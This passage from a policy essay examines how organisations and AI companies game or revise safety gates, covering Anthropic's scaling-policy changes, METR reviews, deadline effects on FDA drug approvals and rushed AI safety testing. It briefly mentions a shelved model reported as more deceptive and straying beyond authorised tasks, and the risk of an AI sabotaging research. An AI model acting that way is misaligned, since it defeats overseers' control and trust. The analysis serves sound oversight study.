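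Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If the controls did nothing, certified organisations would have to be, for other reasons, only a fifth as likely to claim as others to produce an 80% gap, and less than a twelfth as likely to produce a 92% gap. Not all of them volunteered in the usual sense, since 35% said their main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it, which was the most common answer. The controls probably prevent a substantial share of losses, but nobody can say how much without a comparison that accounts for selection.

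According to the DSIT evaluation, a 2015 study showed that the Cyber Essentials technical controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities open to attack over the internet. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports from the same study that the controls completely mitigated 131 of 200 vulnerabilities, or about 66%. The higher figure presumably includes partial mitigation, and the difference is large for a rule-writer deciding what should earn credit.

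Badva and colleagues then reconstructed 45 real breaches as fault trees, using reports from a company that manages other firms' security. They marked each point where one of the five controls could have blocked the attacker, and found the controls could have stopped most attacks at the start. This finding is their judgement of what would have happened, and it assumes the controls would have worked as intended.

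The most important difference here between Cyber Essentials and a conjunctive gate is that a company needs all five controls and can't pick the cheapest. If the insurance figures are roughly right, the scheme's success supports naming a short list of measures known to work, and suggests that a modest check can be worth having. A more extensive certificate such as ISO 27001 doesn't guarantee the basics. Of the 53 organisations in the DSIT survey that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

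Once an attacker was inside, the five controls were often not enough. Badva and colleagues found that organisations also needed measures such as back-ups and monitoring, which limit the damage from a successful attack. A gate that lifts when a developer blocks one step of an attack gives no credit for such measures.

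## Checking the prediction against AI companies' capability thresholds

AI companies have written their own safety gates and decide when those gates apply and when to change them, whereas hospitals and card-handling companies follow rules that others wrote. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards.

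Much of the public evidence about how companies act near a threshold concerns Anthropic, because it publishes its old policies, its reasons for changing them and several outside reviews. Companies that disclose less give critics less evidence, so the amount of criticism is a poor guide to which company behaves worst.

### Three ways to lift the bar on release

The usual promise is that if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place before release. Written as a gate:

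release barred = ability X declared and safeguards judged inadequate

A company can avoid being stopped by a capability threshold by declining to declare that its model has the capability, lowering the standard its safeguards must meet, or adding safeguards until they meet the standard. If the model does have the capability, only adding safeguards makes anyone safer.

These policies only partly match a plain conjunctive gate, because the standard usually requires several safeguards at once. Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 standard (ASL-3) in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company described filters on users' requests and the model's answers, a wider monitoring system, rewards for outsiders who found weaknesses, and more than 100 security controls. No single safeguard would have lifted the restriction, whereas each of the other two exits takes only one decision. A demanding list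 of safeguards can therefore give a developer who wants to save money a reason to change the definitions instead, which takes almost no engineering.

The rule behind ASL-3 made it harder to avoid declaring an ability. The higher standard applied if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. To avoid the higher standard, Anthropic had to make the case that the model fell short.

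### Declaring a dangerous ability

Anthropic replaced most of this system with version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, one reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. A declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development, so the policy could have produced a misleading picture of the risk.

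Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, has described that incentive. The old policy's highest thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Karnofsky understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without halting or drastically slowing development.

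Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would have brought the public little benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the company's risk assessments were under commercial pressure. He wanted to replace the old policy, so he had a reason to dwell on its faults, but company insiders rarely volunteer that such pressure exists. His account is much weaker evidence about whether the pressure changed any decision, since he is judging his own colleagues.

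In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that its policy required it. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer looking for the easiest way to avoid the safeguards would have argued that the model was below the threshold. However, Anthropic had prepared for ASL-3 and could meet it without stopping work, so applying it was far less disruptive than declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have been.

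The second decision concerned the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a case explaining how it had mitigated the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

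Anthropic's February risk report relied on a survey of 16 staff for much of its case on automated research, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys (METR, 2026). Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues might disagree, at 95% confidence.

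Two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. Anthropic had already started doing much of the work that the old threshold required voluntarily, even though the change looks like a way to escape a gate that the company could no longer honestly pass. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

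### Lowering the required standard

The best-known dispute over lowering a standard concerns theft by employees. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's filters. The original standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

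Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the next day. On his reading, the standard no longer covered attacks by any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders did not know how many employees had this access, but he guessed that it could be a large share of the technical staff. He doubted that a company that could not resist its own staff could resist criminal groups, since they often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

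Greenblatt also thought the timing suggested that Anthropic's safeguards met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might briefly have been breaking its own policy. He acknowledged possible innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. He did not consider slightly weaker security for Opus 4 a big deal in itself, and was more worried that outsiders had no way to check.

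Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in a changelog, which also appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many amateurs getting weapons advice from an unfiltered model. They were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate research, the company was mostly worried that the AI itself would sabotage its work, which doesn't depend on theft.

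Greenblatt disagreed with both arguments. Someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread, and a careless or hostile developer could use a stolen research model to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security also had to protect every model up to the next threshold, including some much more capable than Opus 4.

The company's reasons why it might not need the old standard do not explain why it made the change eight days before a release. Karnofsky's account suggests a possible explanation. Some staff thought ASL-3 required the company to protect the weights against sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard was lower, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard. The company had to settle the question when it applied the standard, so even an honest clarification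 would probably have come just before the release.

The timing is only modest evidence of gaming. If a company releases a major model every 90 days, a change made on a random date has about a 9% chance of falling in the eight days before a release. Coincidence is therefore fairly unlikely, but the timing is consistent both with a company finding an ambiguity in its standard and with it finding that it was about to fail. In either case, Anthropic changed the standard to one it could meet.

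Anthropic had made another convenient change to its policy six weeks earlier, on 31 March 2025. It dropped its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and said that thresholds did not naturally fall into discrete levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the missing definition on the day Opus 4 came out, and a company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

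The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as an independent body to hold it accountable. This process makes a careless change less likely, but it probably does less to stop a change that the whole leadership wants, because the board only has to consult the trust.

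### Adding safeguards

The gate led to real safeguards. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks for the dangerous uses that ASL-3 covers. Researchers prioritized the filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist jailbreaks.

He thinks that coordination mattered even more than the research. The filters had to run inside the company's products without slowing them too much, and on other companies' platforms that offered the same models. Staff had to handle requests for exemptions and complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and a publicly declared goal with a senior employee responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate.

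Karnofsky is less sure that the result justified the effort. He is also ambivalent about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire and build more, but it concentrated attention on protecting model weights. One prominent measure limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out something as large as a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

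This is a mild form of the multitasking problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Because the policy named weight theft, Anthropic shifted effort towards preventing it. Unlike the builder in their example, Anthropic continued the unmeasured work, and the measured work was valuable in itself.

A safeguard can also count toward passing a gate without running everywhere it should. Anthropic first deployed models with the bioweapon filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' chats. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When the company disclosed the gap, it raised its rating of the relevant risk, though to no higher than "low".

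The gap looks like an honest failure, similar to the disconnected trip at Grangemouth, because a company that wanted the filters only for show would have had little reason to publish it. Contractors are also a much smaller group than the public. Still, for eleven months, anyone who relied on Anthropic's account of its safeguards would have overestimated them.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it could have dropped any safeguards it had built only for the gate. Williams and Freund report that it lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised to maintain ASL-3 protection whatever its competitors did. It did withdraw its commitment to build security that could keep out state-level attackers, though the old policy had already let it relax that commitment if rivals lacked equivalent protection. Anthropic may have kept the filters because it believed in them, because it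 had already paid for most of the work, or because removing them would have been embarrassing.

### When Anthropic guarantees an outside review

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, contains a conjunctive gate of its own. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It says it is working towards regular outside review of these reports, but guarantees one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review:

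review guaranteed = (highly capable and significantly redacted) or trust requests it

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That can happen in two ways. The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably in part because AI is doing the research. The second route also requires two conditions together. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that further acceleration looks likely.

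A report is "significantly redacted" if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide whether a report meets this definition, and the wording suggests that any one of them is enough. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object if they think the public version is significantly redacted, which makes it fairly difficult to deny that a heavily redacted report meets the definition.

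The first condition has no such protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the policy lets nobody outside management declare a model highly capable. A company that wanted to avoid a guaranteed review would therefore do better to dispute that its model is highly capable than to dispute the redactions, for example by attributing faster progress to more computing power or more staff.

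A single credit rule treats the two exits as equal, but they also affect the public differently. Outsiders can judge the evidence for themselves if Anthropic avoids a review by redacting less, but they may get neither the evidence nor the review if it avoids one by concluding that a model is not highly capable.

The trust's power to request a review, which Anthropic added in April 2026, is a sensible remedy because it lets a body other than management start a review without proving either condition. However, the trust can request a private review instead of a public one, and it has to know enough to recognize when a review is needed, though Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company.

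Before the trust gained this power, Williams and Freund complained in their analysis of version 3.0 that the conditions for independent review were narrow and that Anthropic would effectively be assessing itself. In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond the guarantee. METR reviewed parts of both the February and August 2026 reports, although Anthropic had not declared any model over the threshold.

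A voluntary review can have weaker terms, though. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review of the August report's section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and to redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication. Under the guaranteed process, reviewers would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked.

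### The threshold that Anthropic declared in November 2026

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

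The policy's example of doubling shows how close those figures are. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, progress is 9-fold, and doubling the rate produces two years' progress in one, or 81-fold (9²). A rate of 1.97 times normal gives about 76-fold (9^1.97). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's range for the acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3, which in the same example is 17-fold to 729-fold. Evidence that rough cannot distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold. The threshold is a notch, like the one in China's tax break, but here the figure that decided the outcome was mostly a matter of judgement.

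On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also published a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and the assessment lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

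Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because research methods that double a company's rate of progress would be valuable to its rivals and could speed up the whole industry. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

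That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings and the policy to mean that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

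This declaration is evidence against the prediction that companies will always deny a dangerous ability. It also fits Karnofsky's argument that people assess risk more honestly when the answer has less drastic consequences, since by November a declaration no longer implied a pause. However, METR had just published its findings, and misleading investors in a securities filing can bring serious legal trouble. Any of these three factors could have been enough to prompt the declaration, and we can't tell from one case which mattered.

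The declaration has consequences, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its risk reports. If the next report, due by mid-February 2027, covers a highly capable model and is redacted as heavily as METR's assessment, the guarantee of a full review should apply.

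### Clauses that depend on rivals

A company can also make its standard depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how the 2024 version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

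Version 3.4 reverses the starting point. Security against state-level attackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances:

delay required if needed = highly capable and (clear lead or all rivals careful)

"Clear lead" means clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. "All rivals careful" means strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained that risk. Anthropic would then delay until its overall safeguards were at least as good as its competitors'.

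A single careless rival close behind is enough to make both conditions false, so a competitor can release Anthropic from its duty to delay without either company adding a safeguard. Anthropic also has no duty to delay when it knows too little about a rival to tell whether a scenario applies, which it warns will often be the case. Under the old ASL-3 rule, by contrast, uncertainty about a model meant stronger safeguards. Anthropic could still choose to delay under the new clauses, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

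OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reservations. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than that developer's.

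In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's clause because it lists no tests that the company must pass first. OpenAI's clause is safer as written, because the company must meet every test before it can relax anything, and outsiders would know if it did. But at both companies, management makes the key judgements about whether safeguards are adequate.

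The two companies have also changed which abilities their thresholds cover. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, saying it would handle those risks by other means. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model that was very good at changing people's minds could therefore reach a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

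### Gaming, honest revision and competition

A company that wanted to avoid its own gates would loosen them whenever they were about to restrict it. One that was learning from experience would tighten some and loosen others. The main revisions to Anthropic's policy include both kinds:

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early threshold for autonomous AI triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards; the maximum interval between full assessments rises from three months to six | New threshold for speeding up AI research |
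| March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; security against states becomes a recommendation | Regular risk reports, which also cover some unreleased models |
| April 2026 | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
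| July 2026 | Fewer staff are guaranteed access to unredacted reports | The company must disclose that it has made redactions |

The July revision also clarified that the threshold for automated research is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows, for example because other inputs are growing more slowly. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. This change narrowed the gate, but four months later the company still declared that it had met the threshold.

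Stricter changes appear on as many dates in the table as looser ones, but the changes differ in how much they burden or relieve Anthropic. Most of the looser ones reduced what Anthropic might have to build or how long it might have to wait. The stricter ones mostly added thresholds that its models had not reached, or required it to disclose more. This roughly fits the choice model, because disclosure usually burdens a developer much less than delay. A sincere company would also make these changes if it had concluded that delaying alone would not make the world safer.

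Anthropic itself argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real problem. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, which could bind every developer at once.

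They have two other concerns. Many people had believed that the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so some now trust its other commitments less. Other companies may also use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

Competition and gaming are hard to separate, because a company under competitive pressure has the strongest reason to game its rules and the best excuse for changing them. Anthropic's record contains no clear example of the company falsely denying that a model had a capability in order to release it. The company kept the safeguards that were manageable, but changed a standard when meeting it would have required a long pause.

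## Allowing for deadlines

A launch date gives developers more reasons to choose a quick mitigation, even if they would willingly pay for a better one. They have to rule out any mitigation that would take longer than the time left, and whoever checks the one they choose has less time to find its faults. People also tend to settle open questions in the last days before a deadline, when they have little time for any of them.

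The worked example with the input filter and the list of destinations treated delay as a daily cost, so enough liability could outweigh it. A fixed deadline is stricter because no amount of liability can extend it. With ten days left, the developer has time to install the filter, which takes three days, but not the list, which takes 15, even if it expects to pay for all the harm. It could launch with the filter and add the list later, but once the gate has lifted, it gives the developer no reason to do so.

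Short checks also make weak mitigations look better than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have a 5% chance each day of finding the flaw in a filter. They have about a 95% chance of finding it in 60 days (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but only about a 30% chance in a week. So after a week of tests, there is about a 70% chance that the filter looks as sound as a safeguard with no flaw. A hurried developer may therefore choose a token mitigation without realizing how weak it is.

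### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best evidence on bunching comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, has aimed to review nine in ten applications on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs and was 12 months for standard drugs until 1997, when it became ten. A drug that misses its date no longer counts towards the year's target, so the agency has less reason to hurry it.

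In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs that were still waiting. Under the six-month limit, that rate was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. There was no such peak before the limit. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 under the original deadline to month ten under the new one, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

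Researchers disagree about whether the rush made drugs less safe. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. The paper counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

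The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, said many were also missing from the agency's records, and published his raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. These are about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, respectively, so reclassifying a few can noticeably change the result. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three.

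The 2012 paper used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease treated and other factors. Approval in the last two months before a deadline was associated with 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors, are about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size of any effect is very uncertain.

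FDA officials Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and omitted obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. A later paper by the three and two colleagues, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), covered 219 drugs and again found no link with the timing of the review. But only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new warnings, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

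Researchers outside the agency did find a link. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments for a median of 11.7 years. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). Nearly half of the 123 events they counted were FDA safety communications. Including these gave them more data but also brought in problems less serious than withdrawals.

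Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had about half as many problems. Straightforward drugs probably leave the queue early, so those still waiting near the deadline may be riskier to begin with. This could explain part of the difference, even after statistical adjustment. Together, the studies show that deadlines change when the FDA decides. Deadlines probably also reduce safety somewhat, but this is not certain.

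Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the final stages of review suffered most. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about doses and dangers. Carpenter's team found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. Drugs approved just before the deadline seemed even less likely to go before one, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

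In these studies, the reviewer faced the deadline while the drug's developer waited for an answer. We can therefore learn from them how carefully someone checks a product under time pressure, but very little about which safeguard a developer would build. At an AI company, the people who build a safeguard and many of those who test it work for the same employer and towards the same launch date. The pressure on testers could well be stronger there than at the FDA, because the FDA doesn't lose sales when it misses a deadline.

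### Year-ends and holidays

Regulators also hurry to finish work before dates that carry no formal penalty. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

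Formal targets can't easily explain this, because they differ between countries and run from the date of each application. The researchers think officials finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. With the fullest controls, the American estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual level, but the European one is significant. The difference was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December.

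Cohen and colleagues tested some innocent explanations. One was that officials saved their hardest cases for December, but December's drugs were no more novel than those in other months. Another was that companies timed risky applications to get a lax December review, but the drugs due for a decision that month were no more dangerous than the rest.

The researchers' lowest estimate is that the rush leads to 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. They multiplied 77 December approvals by 1,200 adverse reports per drug, took 20% of the total as the excess, and assumed that 7.6% of those reports were deaths. The estimate assumes that the drugs caused every extra reported death, but a report records only a suspicion. It also leaves out patients who benefited from a faster or more lenient decision, so the researchers don't claim that the rush did harm overall.

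They also consider why officials in a hurry approve drugs instead of rejecting them. An approval is visible at once and pleases companies and patients, whereas any harm appears much later. In Downing and colleagues' data, the median time from approval to a first safety problem was 4.2 years. A manager deciding whether to launch an AI product faces a similar imbalance, and the December results suggest that even an informal target, such as the end of a quarter, could cause a rush.

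### Time pressure in software teams

Software teams are a closer comparison for the developer's situation. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*. Among the quantitative results on quality, nine showed a decline under time pressure and three showed an improvement. Two of those three were not statistically significant, and the third was a simple correlation.

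However, pressure mostly made people more efficient. Seven results showed a gain, two showed a gain that reversed when the pressure became too great, and two showed a loss. The reviewers concluded that small to medium pressure helps efficiency.

Moderate time pressure did little or no measurable harm in some experiments. In one, 54 people wrote test cases and reviewed requirements, and those under pressure worked faster without a significant loss of quality. In another, on manual testing, each hurried tester found fewer faults in total but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers could find 71% more faults than unhurried ones for the same total effort. An AI company with only a week for tests could therefore make up some of the loss by adding testers, but the extra testers would not find faults that take any one person a month to uncover.

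Hurried teams often cut back on checking. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. Developers interviewed for other studies described skipping code reviews, tests and documentation. At one telecoms company, time pressure was the root cause of 70% of the faults in how a function worked internally, but only 17% of the cases where a function was missing or did the wrong thing. A safeguard built under the same pressure would be present on launch day but might not work properly, so from outside it could look like a token mitigation.

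At another telecoms company, the pressure on developers came from money rather than time. A technical problem needed a single company-wide solution, but each team was protecting its own budget, and at least 12 teams applied the same cheap patch instead.

*Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) measured code debt, the estimated time needed to fix poorly written code, across 371 releases of eight open-source projects with regular release dates. In some projects, code debt grew before more than half of the releases, while in others it stayed roughly level. A regular schedule may relieve some of the deadline pressure. Jenkins, one of the eight, publishes a release every week, so a change that isn't ready can go into the next one.

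Time pressure can have surprising benefits. Edbert and colleagues describe two experiments by other researchers in which a higher chance of an unrealistic deadline led to better software. Perhaps people see less point in taking shortcuts when they are likely to miss the deadline anyway. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment on buying software in which people searched for information best when they were short of time and also had to justify their choice in writing.

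These studies mostly measured defects, poor code or customer satisfaction, so they are only indirect evidence about security, where rare faults matter more.

### Testing time at AI companies

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before it released the model in March 2023. Testers had far less time with some later models. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

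The Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), reported that staff and outside groups now had just days to test OpenAI's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

That reply is somewhat persuasive, because automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks. But these tests cover only what their designers anticipated, and an ability that takes two months to discover is probably one that nobody expected. Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources and concerned only OpenAI. They are fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing, but they don't show that it chose weaker safeguards as a result.

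In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

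OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is strong evidence that developers don't always put a launch date ahead of safety. A company determined to keep to its schedule could have lowered the standard or added a superficial fix. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have set it back by weeks rather than a whole generation of models. Shelving a model with no replacement close behind might have been harder. Outsiders also can't tell how many other launches went ahead after borderline results.

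In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay at an earlier stage of development. He said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues.

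Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. If they are right, the delay would barely slow AI down. It could still be worthwhile because six weeks is long enough to build safeguards that a team would otherwise have to skip, a benefit the forecast doesn't measure.

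Who benefits from extra time depends on where in the schedule it falls. Starting six weeks late gives engineers longer to secure their systems before the new model exists. Unless the release also moves, testers get no extra time before it and could end up with less.

### Waiting periods

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI more powerful. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

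Unlike a deadline, a waiting period sets the earliest date for a decision. A company gains nothing by finishing its tests before the wait ends, so a 10-day test causes no extra delay if the wait is 14 days. A 30-day test would still delay the decision by 16 days. The end of the wait may also become a target, as the FDA's review limits and even the end of the year did.

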